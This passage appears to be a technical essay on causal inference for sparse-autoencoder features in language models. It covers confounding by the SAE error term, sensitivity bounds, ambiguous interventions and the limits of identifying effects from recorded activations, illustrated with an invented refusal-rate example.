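Deleting words works well for a feature that responds to a short list of them. A "harmful request" feature probably responds to combinations of individually harmless words, and deleting those would also delete much of what the request is about. SAEs don't remove this difficulty. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to steer a model into writing texts that differ in a chosen feature. Simple estimates of the feature's effect on later outcomes were still substantially biased because each text mixes the feature with other characteristics, which the team had to correct for separately.

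### Assuming a limit instead of measuring it

Γ is infinite when measured against the full activation, but a researcher can define the limit in terms of potential outcomes. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2020) uses a number c, the most that knowing a case's potential outcome could change its probability of treatment. Many activations lead to the same outcome, so this probability can stay well away from 0 and 1 even though each activation fixes T. In the full invented table, c is about 0.32. With T active on 30% of the prompts, a c of 0.7 or more excludes nothing, so it gives the no-assumption range.

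Γ has a similar version, which is about 4.6 in the invented table and gives a range of [0.26, 0.80]. Sensitivity analysis therefore remains possible for a deterministic network, but a reader can't calculate either number without the missing outcomes. Masten and colleagues recommend reporting how far one can relax the assumption before a conclusion fails. In the example, the claim that T promotes refusal holds up to Γ = 8, and readers have to judge whether the confounding could be stronger than that.

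For a graded feature, a limit on how fast the outcome can change with the feature's strength removes the need for overlap. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) derives bounds from such limits, which the analyst has to specify in advance. In the earlier example, where feature T can be off, weak or strong, suppose that one step in strength can change the probability of refusal by at most 0.3 on any prompt. The effect of strong T compared with T off then lies in [−0.23, 0.57], instead of [−0.34, 0.86] without the assumption.

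A limit on the rate of change cannot exclude a zero effect, because a feature that does nothing satisfies every such limit. Zhang's second assumption, that cases with nearly the same treatment level would respond alike on average, can exclude it. He derives this assumption from a probability of treatment that varies smoothly given the confounders, but a full activation fixes each feature's strength. For a network, one would have to assume directly that prompts that activate a feature to similar degrees are also similar in everything else that affects refusal.

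## How well do learned features stand in for the full set of confounders?

If an explanation reported every active SAE feature instead of a few, it would leave out only the SAE's error term, H − Ĥ. This term can contain a strong confounder even though SAE developers usually report that it is small, because the usual scores measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activation or preserves the model's predictions.

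### How much the error term contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error terms of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error, so much of it is systematic rather than noise. In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed.

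The most common score for an SAE is the share of the activation's variance that its reconstruction explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading it can be. In many language models a few entries of the activation take extremely large values at certain tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reproduce that direction almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is w, then approximately

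unexplained share overall = (1 − w) × unexplained share outside that direction.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 1/890. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the unexplained variance outside it by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

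### Why a small error can have a large effect

Variance doesn't measure how much the readout F uses each part of the activation. In another invented example, an activation has two independent components with variances 99 and 1, and refusal depends only on the second. An SAE that reproduced only the first would explain 99% of the variance but lose everything relevant to refusal.

Real SAEs show a milder version of this. When He and colleagues allowed 160 active features instead of 80, the explained variance hardly changed, but the model generally predicted text better from the reconstruction, so it was using information in the extra features.

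A second kind of score directly compares the model's next-token predictions when it runs on the reconstruction with its original predictions. On the usual scale, 1 means the predictions are as good as before and 0 means they are as bad as if the activation had been deleted. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.982 and 0.997, but those SAEs had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features active at a time, so an explanation that names five of those features leaves the rest in U.

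A score of 0.997 is an average over all the tokens of ordinary text. The first few tokens of a model's reply may determine whether it refuses, and an SAE could lose the information relevant to refusal with almost no change in the average.

Some evidence suggests that the error term is mostly harmless. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares it with the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the model's prediction loss fastest. The error was nearly perpendicular to that direction, and the model predicted slightly better from the reconstruction than from the original activation. Restoring only the part of the error along the gradient improved the predictions further, so the SAE had also discarded some useful information. But these results concern next-token prediction in general, and a change that doesn't affect the average loss could still make the model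 comply with a request it would have refused.

The error term can confound a feature's effect only if it is associated with the feature, and neither score measures that. The error term can also carry part of the feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes interventions on single features in an agreement task, with predictions of how each would change a logit difference. Predictions that used the exact feature strengths after the intervention, but the error term from before it, were wrong by 0.27 on average. Predictions that used only approximate feature strengths were wrong by 0.15. The exact strengths did worse because the error term also changes, and its change normally cancels part of the change in the features. The test covered one pair of SAEs, but it shows that holding the error term fixed can remove part of the effect one wants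 to measure.

### Using SAE features to adjust for the topic of a text

Social scientists have tested more directly whether learned features can replace confounders. They study outcomes outside the model, such as whether people share a news article, and use a language model only to summarize the text. An article's topic may influence both the device someone reads it on and whether they share it, so a study of the device's effect on sharing has to adjust for topic.

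In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) used 18,331 newsgroup posts and 62,007 EU legal documents with known topic labels, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. In one setting, posts about computers had an 88% chance of treatment and other posts 50%. The treatment raised the outcome by 2, and the topic raised it by 0.5. The estimators had access to the texts but not to the labels. The team trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. It had 128 features, 32 of them active for each text.

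They estimated the effect in two ways. Matching compares treated and untreated texts whose features all fall into the same ranges, and discards texts without a match. Double machine learning combines a model that predicts the treatment with one that predicts the outcome. Coverage is the share of 100 simulations in which the confidence interval contained the true effect.

| Confounder | Bias with no adjustment | Double ML on embeddings: bias | Double ML on SAE features: bias, coverage | Matching on SAE features: bias, coverage | Treated texts kept by matching |
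|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.048, 0% | 0.036, 91% | 0.29% |
| Religion or not | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.029, 0% | 0.006, 92% | 0.40% |
| Three topics | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.054, 0% | 0.021, 95% | 0.30% |
| Five overlapping legal topics | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.132, 0% | 0.034, 92% | 0.25% |

The SAE features did much better than the embeddings they were computed from, and adjusting for the embeddings was worse than not adjusting at all. The embeddings contain at least as much information as the features, so the features probably did better because simple models can use them more easily, as Zhong and colleagues suspect.

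The confidence intervals had 0% coverage even though the bias was only 0.03, because they reflected sampling error alone and were narrower than the bias.

Matching gave good coverage by discarding more than 99% of the treated texts. Discarding them does no harm in the simulation because the treatment has the same effect on every text. In the prompt example, the feature's effect depends on whether the prompt mentions a weapon, so an estimate from the few prompts with close matches could be far from the average effect. With only the SAE features needed to predict the treatment, matching retained 5% to 82% of the treated newsgroup posts, but coverage fell to between 65% and 77%.

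The simulated confounding was also mild. In the settings with one topic, the topic could shift the outcome only a quarter as much as the treatment could, so even the unadjusted estimates were roughly right.

The procedure adds features until the remaining ones no longer improve the prediction of the treatment. If it ends up using nearly all of them, as it did with a 32-feature SAE and the more complex topics, the dictionary is probably too small. The dictionary may still be too small even if the procedure stops early, because the procedure can't test for a confounder that no feature represents.

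### A formula for omitted information

In other studies the treatment is a property of the text itself. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the isolated effect of such a property as the average difference it makes when the rest of the text varies in the same way with and without it. No summary captures the rest of a text completely, so they bound the error that an incomplete summary causes:

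|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

The bound uses the same product of two errors as the bias formula of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, but it separates the terms a reader can compute from those they can't. The next table gives each term for the 1,000 invented prompts, where the summary contains only T and the omitted information is U.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting the outcome from the treatment and the summary | 0.373 |
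| ν | Typical size of the balancing weights, which grow when the summary nearly determines the treatment | 2.18 |
| C_Y | Typical change in the predicted outcome when the omitted information is added, divided by σ | 0.564 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in ν² when the omitted information is added | 1.127 |

The product is 0.52, which gives the same lower limit of 0.18 as before. Anyone with the record can calculate σ and ν, but C_Y and C_D depend on the omitted information.

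Lin and colleagues call σ² the fidelity of the summary, but it also includes randomness that no summary could remove, so a large σ² does not necessarily mean that the summary is poor. In the prompt example, σ² is 0.139, of which 0.095 comes from the model's random sampling of tokens and only 0.044 from omitting U.

Dividing the estimate by σν also gives a robustness value, here 0.70/0.81 = 0.86. The sign of the effect is certain as long as C_Y × C_D is below that number. In the example, the product is 0.64.

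A richer summary usually lowers σ and raises ν. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten known word categories. They treated one category at a time as the property of interest and adjusted for between two and nine of the others. When the outcome was linear, adding categories mostly moved the estimates closer to the true effect. When it was nonlinear, the estimated effect of internet slang started to move away from the true effect after six categories. The robustness value fell at the same point, which would have warned a researcher who didn't know the true effect.

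Their second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and treated a clinical trial's result as the truth. The treatment was the drug each poster took, and the outcome was whether the poster lost more than 5% of their body weight. They tried about a dozen summaries of the posts. Every 95% confidence interval contained the trial's result, but also zero. They did not report coverage over repeated samples. The trial is also an imperfect standard, since its patients had type 2 diabetes and took fixed doses.

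Lin and colleagues judged which values of C_Y and C_D are plausible by leaving out information they had. The lower bound on the point estimate did not fall to zero when they dropped a relevant word category, such as exercise, or masked the drug names and weights in the posts. This result is reassuring only if the information missing from the summary is no more important than what they removed.

### Texts written by steering a model

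Feldman and colleagues tried to avoid confounding by generating the texts. They took 300 texts from each of three datasets and had language models respond to them while steering one SAE feature at 25 strengths, which produced 607,500 responses. If every strength was applied to the same prompts, comparing two strengths would be a fair experiment on steering. But they wanted the effect of the feature, so they compared the 20% of responses with the highest measured values of the feature to the 20% with the lowest.

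Because steering can also change other properties of a text, they bound the resulting bias using two quantities: δ is how far those properties differ between the groups after adjustment, and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of that difference. Their theorem gives a maximum bias of 2Lδ, but their proof establishes the tighter bound Lδ. In the prompt example, U is 1 on 80% of prompts with T active and 9% of the others, so δ is 0.71, and U changes the refusal rate by at most 0.77. The tighter bound is therefore 0.55, which makes the effect at least 0.15, whereas 2Lδ would leave the sign of the effect unknown.

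In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, the true average effect was 5. Adjusting for full embeddings of the responses gave an average bias of about 4, because a response's treatment group can be predicted almost perfectly from its embedding. They removed the treatment information from the embeddings, either by subtracting what the treatment predicts from each dimension or by dropping the direction of greatest variation. This reduced the average bias to between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on the method and the language model. They do not report coverage.

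These results excluded features that responded poorly to steering. For such features in Qwen2.5-7B, the average bias was 379 with the subtraction method and 0.8 with one direction dropped. The simulation also favours the correction because the team computed the outcomes from the corrected embeddings, so the correction could not have discarded a confounder. The simulation therefore tests whether the method restores overlap, but not whether the learned summary contains all the confounders.

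### Testing explanations of a model's own output

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) study effects on a model's predictions instead of on readers. They built three datasets for diagnosing diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. For each, they wrote equations for how concepts such as a candidate's race influence one another, and had a language model write texts from the resulting values. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same random values, template and writer's persona. The resulting change in the explained model's output is the known effect for that text.

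The benchmark scores explanations in two ways. Error distance measures how far the explanation's estimated effects are from the known ones, and order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation ranks two changes correctly. A confounded explanation can do badly on both. T has a raw difference of 0.70 and a true effect of 0.29. If a second feature had a raw difference of 0.50 and a true effect of 0.40, ranking by raw difference would wrongly put T first. The best methods in the benchmark matched each text with similar texts, using representations from a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, but they still left substantial room for improvement. Both scores evaluate single estimates rather than intervals, so there is no coverage to report.

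Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the texts are synthetic. The known effects also include any downstream effects of a change. If race influences education in the equations, the effect of race includes the effect of changing the education described in the text. Lin and colleagues' isolated effect would exclude this.

The benchmark also shows why effects in the world and effects in a model need separate evidence. Fine-tuned models could reproduce the effects that the equations specified. GPT-4o's predictions, however, hardly changed when the team altered demographic concepts, so an accurate estimate of how race affects hiring would have described GPT-4o poorly.

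### Applying this to a network's own features

Lin and colleagues' formula works for any outcome, including refusal. A publisher could also copy their calibration by dropping one reported feature from W, calculating the resulting C_Y and C_D, and publishing them as a scale for judging the features in U. The scale could mislead, because the thousands of features in U may together matter far more than any one feature in W. If the omitted information is the full activation, C_D is infinite for the same reason that Γ is.

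The success rates of the text studies are harder to transfer to networks. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, a random draw decided which texts on the same topic received the treatment. Inside a network, the activation determines the treatment T without a random draw. Good results with newsgroup topics therefore don't show that adjusting for SAE features would remove the confounding between one SAE feature and refusal.

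A network allows a stricter test because researchers can measure the effect of a specified edit instead of simulating an outcome. They could estimate a feature's effect from ordinary runs, adjusting for the other SAE features, and compare that estimate with the measured effect. None of these studies made that comparison. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) comes closer. It gives an exact formula for the gap between a probe's estimate and an edit's effect, and one of the formula's three terms is for omitted variables.

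## Does changing a feature have a single effect?

The bounds so far assume that setting T to 1 instead of 0 has a single effect. But many different activations share the value T = 1, and if they lead to different refusal rates, Y(1) has no single value and consistency fails. The earlier bounds all relied on consistency in their first step, which used the observed outcome of a prompt with T active as Y(1).

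### The cholesterol trials

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that researchers once thought total cholesterol caused heart disease, so they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets could change the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

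Spirtes and Scheines (2004) call such an intervention ambiguous in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented example, a person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.1 probability of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, but 0.8 if HDL is low and LDL is high. The rate in the whole population works out at 0.48, so setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it.

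They consider four ways to say what the intervention does. The most informative is to give the entire range of effects. One could also put probabilities on the different versions, or answer "can't tell". The fourth is to give a single number from the range, which is misleading. A randomised trial produces this kind of answer, because nothing in its results shows that they depend on the choice of diet. A steering experiment has the same weakness. Testing one steering vector on 10,000 prompts gives a precise estimate for that vector, but doesn't show what another vector with the same effect on T would do.

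### Four ways to set the same feature

In the invented table with U restored, the refusal rate with T active is 1.00 if U = 1 and 0.50 if U = 0. With T inactive, it is 0.90 or 0.13. The effect of T therefore depends on what the edit does to U:

| What the edit does to U | Refusal, T active everywhere | Refusal, T inactive everywhere | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it as it was | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
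| Copies it from a random prompt that already has the desired T | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sets it to 0 when activating T and to 1 when deactivating T | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| Sets it to 1 when activating T and to 0 when deactivating T | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

All four edits set T correctly. The raw difference of 0.70 is exactly right for the second edit, which replaces the whole activation with one from another prompt, but it is badly confounded for the first. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a relation between aggregated variables is confounded can depend on how one carries out the intervention.

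The last two effects lie outside the no-assumption range of [−0.17, 0.83]. That range assumes that setting T to 1 changes nothing on the 300 prompts where T is already 1, but an edit that also resets U changes some of those prompts. If the edit instead leaves alone every prompt that already has the desired T, and may set U freely on the others, the effect lies in [0.21, 0.79], inside the no-assumption range. Clamping a graded feature to a fixed strength doesn't meet this condition, because it also changes prompts on which the feature is already active.

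A reader can sometimes detect the ambiguity in a published record. If the refusal rate among prompts with T active varies with another reported feature by more than sampling error can explain, then the activations that share T = 1 must differ in their readout. A confounder outside the activation can't explain the variation, because everything in the prompt that affects refusal passes through H.

### When there is a single effect

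Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, avoid ambiguity by putting two detailed states in the same class exactly when both have the same effect on the outcome. They treat the class as the cause, so it doesn't matter which member an experimenter uses. They tested this on 10,000 images shown to 100 simulated neurons. Their algorithm grouped the images by their effects on the neurons instead of by their appearance. It recovered the four classes that mattered (a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither) and ignored where the bars were.

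For refusal, each class would contain all activations with the same refusal probability. A feature therefore has a single effect under every possible edit only if the refusal probability depends on that feature alone. But then the discarded information U could not affect refusal at a given value of T, so there would be no confounding to bound. If U does confound T, the instruction "set T to 1" is ambiguous when any edit that does so is allowed. The bounds in the earlier sections therefore need to restrict the permitted edits, for example by requiring that U keep its value.

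Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves how much restriction is needed when everything is linear. The theorem, from November 2026, concerns geographical data that agencies publish only as averages over zones. A zone contains n units with weights wᵢ. Unit i's outcome changes by βᵢ for each unit of change in its own Xᵢ. An intervention changes the Xᵢ by amounts sᵢ, and S is the set of permitted changes, which must include all sums and multiples of its members. Changing the zone's average X has a well-defined effect on its average outcome if and only if there is a number b such that

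Σᵢ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b · Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ for every permitted change s.

The effect is then b. To see why, take two permitted interventions that produce the same average X. Their difference s leaves that average unchanged, so Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ = 0. The effect is well defined only if both interventions also produce the same average outcome, so Σᵢ wᵢβᵢsᵢ must be 0 too. The second sum must therefore be zero whenever the first is. Since both sums are linear in s, the second must be a multiple of the first.

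The theorem has two special cases:

- If every change is permitted, the effect is well defined only if all the βᵢ are equal. Changing one unit at a time gives wᵢβᵢ = bwᵢ for each i.
- If the only permitted change is to shift all units by the same amount, the effect is always well defined. It is the weighted average of the βᵢ.

Huang's example has two units of equal weight, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0. Three interventions each lower the average X by 1 but have different effects on the average outcome. Lowering X by 1 in both units reduces the average outcome by 1, lowering it by 2 in only the first reduces the average outcome by 2, and lowering it by 2 in only the second doesn't change the outcome.

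The proof uses only linearity, so it also applies to a feature and a readout that are both linear in the activation. Suppose an edit e changes the feature by a·e and the readout by g·e. If all edits are permitted, the feature has a single effect only if g is a multiple of a, meaning the readout depends on the activation only through the feature. If the only permitted edits are multiples of one direction d that changes the feature, the readout always changes by (g·d)/(a·d) per unit change in the feature. Real readouts are not linear, so this holds only approximately and for small edits.

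The theorem has only two outcomes, a single effect or an unlimited range of effects, but real edits need not fit either. If the condition fails, some permitted edit changes the readout without changing the feature. Depending on how much of that edit is added, the feature's "effect" can be any number. The range is finite only if there is a limit on how much else an edit may change.

### The range that replaces a single effect

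No published work seems to derive this range for a network's features, so the following step is an extrapolation. For each prompt, take all the permitted activations with feature value t and find the lowest and highest readout among them. Let low(t) and high(t) be the averages of these values over the prompts. The effect of setting T to 1 instead of 0 then lies between

low(1) − high(0) and high(1) − low(0).

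An experimenter who can choose the edit separately for each prompt and each value of T can reach both ends of the range. Requiring the same edit on every prompt may narrow the range but cannot widen it. In the invented table, the range is [−0.40, 0.87] if any value of U is allowed.

The simplest case has two dimensions, again with invented numbers. The activation is (h₁, h₂), the feature is T = h₁, and the readout is a refusal score equal to 0.2h₁ + 0.5h₂. Every edit of the form (1, v) raises the feature by exactly 1 and changes the second coordinate by v. Its effect on the score is

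0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × v = 0.2 + 0.5v.

If v may lie anywhere between −r and r, the effect is 0.2 ± 0.5r.

| Largest permitted side change, r | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 exactly |
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.3] |
| 0.4 | [0, 0.4] |
| 1 | [−0.3, 0.7] |

The sign is settled only if r is below 0.4. The two slopes are known exactly here, with no confounder or sampling error. Unlike the earlier ranges, which came from missing information, this one comes from an incomplete question, so more data cannot narrow it.

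With more dimensions, even small side changes can matter. Suppose the activation has 1,000 other coordinates, each with a slope of only 0.05, and the side change can point in any direction with length at most r. The worst direction changes the score by 0.05 × √1000 × r ≈ 1.58r, so the sign of the effect is certain only if r is below about 0.13. A side change of length r in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.05r.

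*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) first measures how well a simple causal model approximates a detailed one by the largest difference between their predictions over all permitted interventions and all background conditions. By that measure, the claim that raising T by 1 raises the score by 0.2 has an error of 0.5r in the two-dimensional case. But the worst case may not be the right standard. The paper notes that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't normally consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest. If we know how the heater works, we can assign a probability to each way of reaching 70°F and use the average error instead.

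Averaging over v gives a single effect instead of a range, but it can hide large differences between edits. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the average effect in the two-dimensional case is 0.2, the same as with no side change, even though 30% of those edits lower the score.

### Choosing an average

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) replaces the set of possible interventions with a single weighted average. In its example, "choose a cheap plan" is ambiguous because there are two types of cheap insurance plan, one with a 0.9 probability of paying a claim and the other with 0.1. The paper weights each type by how often it naturally occurs, given the causes of the choice. The probability that a claim is paid is then 0.74 for customers of one company, which mostly sells the better type, and 0.26 for customers of the other.

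This rule is hard to apply inside a network. The prompt causes the activation and determines it completely, so if a prompt leaves T inactive, it has no natural activation with T active to draw from. If we ignore the prompt and draw from all activations with T active, we get the second edit in the table, which has an effect of 0.70. This correctly measures the effect of replacing the whole activation, but much of that effect comes from U.

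Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, argue that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over its components, whether or not anyone states it. They apply this to instruments. Suppose a random change of wording moves the two coordinates of the activation by δ₁ and δ₂, and affects the refusal score in no other way. The standard instrumental estimate of the feature's effect is the change in the score divided by the change in the feature:

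(0.2δ₁ + 0.5δ₂)/δ₁ = 0.2 + 0.5 × δ₂/δ₁.

This is exactly the effect of the edit (1, δ₂/δ₁), so the wording implicitly determines which of the possible edits is measured. Tsao and colleagues find two conditions under which such an estimate equals the intended effect. Either the components affect the outcome in the same proportions in which they enter the aggregate, or the intended intervention moves them in the same proportions as the instrument does. They consider the second condition contrived in economic policy, but it is less so in a network, where a researcher can construct an edit that moves the components in the same proportions as the wording does.

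*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that random assignment does not solve the problem either. The paper studies treatments that add up several activities, such as the hours a child spends on homework, music and sport. Comparing children who do two activities with children who do one may mean comparing those who do homework and music with those who do only sport. Suppose sport raises a child's score by 3 points, and homework and music raise it by 1 each. The children who do two activities can then gain 2 points while those who do one gain 3, even though every activity helps. In the paper's data on children's skills, some estimates put at least 30–40% of the weight on comparisons in which some activity decreases as the total rises. Estimates without those comparisons were about twice as large. A "danger" feature that counts how many of several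 SAE features are active could mislead in the same way, because refusal could fall as the count rises even if each SAE feature promotes refusal.

### Who decides which edits count?

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) makes whoever builds the simplified model responsible for stating how each high-level intervention is carried out. A model of total cholesterol can be fairly accurate if doctors prescribe only a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, and much less accurate if any diet is allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise attach a list of permitted interventions to every causal model.

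In medicine, the available treatments limit the list of possible interventions. A researcher with full access to a network can write any vector into it, so in practice the limits often come from the tool. For its SAE comparison, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a feature's strength to detect a concept and its decoder direction, the matching column of the matrix D, as the edit. This picks one edit from the set. In the two-dimensional case, the effect would be 0.35 if the decoder direction were (1, 0.3) and −0.1 if it were (1, −0.6). *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the direction can depend on the random seed used in training.

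Changing T while holding everything else fixed doesn't avoid the choice, because what counts as "everything else" depends on the coordinates. Holding h₂ fixed gives the edit (1, 0). But we could equally well describe the activation by h₁ and h₂ − 0.3h₁, and holding h₂ − 0.3h₁ fixed gives the edit (1, 0.3). Adding an SAE's decoder direction holds the strengths of the other features and the error term fixed, but these are the SAE's own coordinates, and nothing in the network singles them out as the right ones.

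Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, find a circularity in how interventions are defined. An intervention on a variable is supposed to affect other variables only through that one, but checking this requires already knowing the causal structure. They propose defining the causal structure from a set of elementary actions instead. They also give an example in which no action isolates the variable. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so more exercise means less of something else, and the health effect of the exercise can't be separated from the effect of what it replaced. Many language models have a similar constraint because they rescale an activation to a standard size before using it, so a larger component in one direction leaves less for the others.

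The measured effect also depends on whether the experimenter keeps the SAE's error term. Adding the edit to the original activation keeps it, while adding the edit to the SAE's reconstruction drops it. Suppose an SAE for the two-dimensional case reproduces h₁ perfectly but always sets h₂ to 0, and that h₂ = 0.6 on some prompt. Adding (1, 0) to the original activation raises the refusal score by 0.2. Adding it to the reconstruction leaves the score 0.1 below the unedited model's, because removing h₂ lowers the score by 0.3.

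Hoang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using the reconstruction in both runs. The missing 0.3 then cancels, but only because this readout is linear. In a real network, the error term can change how strongly the readout responds to the feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an explanation of a circuit can reproduce a model's output while relying on uninterpreted computation in the error terms. If the explanation keeps the error term without interpreting it, the feature's measured effect may depend on information that the explanation doesn't describe.

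### Specifying the edit exactly

A claim avoids this ambiguity, and consistency holds by construction, if it names the exact edit instead of referring to "setting T". For example, "adding 8 times this vector at layer 12 raises the refusal rate by 0.27" is unambiguous because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every later activation and the output scores.

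Economists have also dealt with this problem by studying one specific intervention. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), Imbens recalls discussing the "causal effect of child poverty" in a 1995 PhD course with Donald Rubin. They considered the question ill-posed because there are many ways to make a poor family better off. The discussion led to a study of one of those ways, winning a lottery.

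This reply narrows the claim. A result about adding one vector does not show what the "harmful request" feature does when a prompt activates it, just as a study of lottery winners does not show what a tax credit or a parent's new job would do for children. Ordinary prompts never add a multiple of a decoder direction to an otherwise unchanged activation, and many steering edits may produce activations that no natural input would. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an extreme version of the reply, which makes claims only about the knobs on the outside of a machine and never about the variables inside it. They call this a "cheap" solution because it gives up on a causal understanding of what happens inside. Researchers name features to gain that understanding.

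A researcher can also make a claim of intermediate strength by naming a family of edits and reporting the range of their effects. If ten ways of activating T all raise the refusal rate by 0.25 to 0.35, it becomes much more plausible that T is responsible. If the effects range from −0.1 to 0.6, the researcher isn't justified in speaking of "the effect of T", however precise each measurement is.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known correct explanations. Only causal scores reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if they included interventions on the variables the explanation left out. The paper's own score could settle after as few as 30 sampled interventions. A small random sample may therefore be enough to estimate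 an average, but it can miss the extremes. In the case with 1,000 extra coordinates, 30 random side changes would almost certainly all have effects far smaller than the worst one, so a researcher who wants the full range has to search for the worst direction, for example by following the gradient of the readout.

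## What do recorded activations say about edits the model never makes by itself?

Naming the exact edit gives a claim one well-defined effect, but a reader may still be unable to work out that effect from a record of ordinary runs. This is true even if the publisher releases the full activation H and the output for every prompt, because the record contains values of the readout F only at activations that natural prompts produce, and an edit usually moves the activation somewhere else.

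In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen treat this as a partial identification problem. They apply Manski's identified set to the effect of editing an SAE feature, and focus on the first-order effect. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the readout F changes with each entry of the activation H. The first-order effect of an edit e is the average of e · ∇F(H) over the prompts. For a small edit, this is close to the full effect, the average of F(H + e) − F(H).

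### Why one record fits every effect

Let V be the span of the record, meaning all directions that one can build by scaling and adding differences between recorded activations. The proof that the record doesn't determine the effect has five steps:

1. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to every direction in V. One exists unless the recorded activations vary in every possible direction.
2. Pick one recorded activation x₁ and define a rival readout, G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁).
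3. At every recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G(x) = F(x). The two readouts produce the same record, and therefore the same correlations, test results and regression coefficients.
4. The gradient of G exceeds the gradient of F by ζ everywhere. The first-order effect of e is therefore larger by ζ · e under G, and so is the full effect.
5. If e has a component e⊥ outside V, let ζ = t · e⊥. The shift is then t‖e⊥‖², which takes every real value as t varies.

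Unless an edit is an exact combination of differences between recorded activations, the identified set for its effect is the whole real line. If the edit differs between prompts, as an ablation does, the same argument applies to the average edit.

Take the two-dimensional refusal score from the previous section, 0.2h₁ + 0.5h₂, and suppose the record contains two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and scores 0 and 0.2. Any readout of the form 0.2h₁ + kh₂ fits both prompts, so they don't determine the effect of an edit that changes h₂. The edit (1, 0.3), for example, changes the score by 0.2 + 0.3k, which is 0.35 for the actual readout (k = 0.5) but −0.4 if k = −2.

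Assuming that the readout's slope changes slowly does not help, because the added term is linear and its slope is constant. The effect of an edit inside V can also be unknown. If the only recorded activations are −1 and 1, the readouts x and x³ agree on both, but at both points x has slope 1 and x³ has slope 3.

### Why a probe mispredicts an edit

Researchers often look for important features with a linear probe, here a regression of the output on one number computed from the activation, such as its extent along a feature's direction. Multiplying the probe's coefficient by the change that an edit makes to that number gives a predicted effect. Guo and colleagues prove that

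predicted effect − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

They give a small example of each term. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the full effect of each edit.

| Term | Activation | Readout | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
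| Omitted-variable term | Two entries that are always equal | The second entry | Add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

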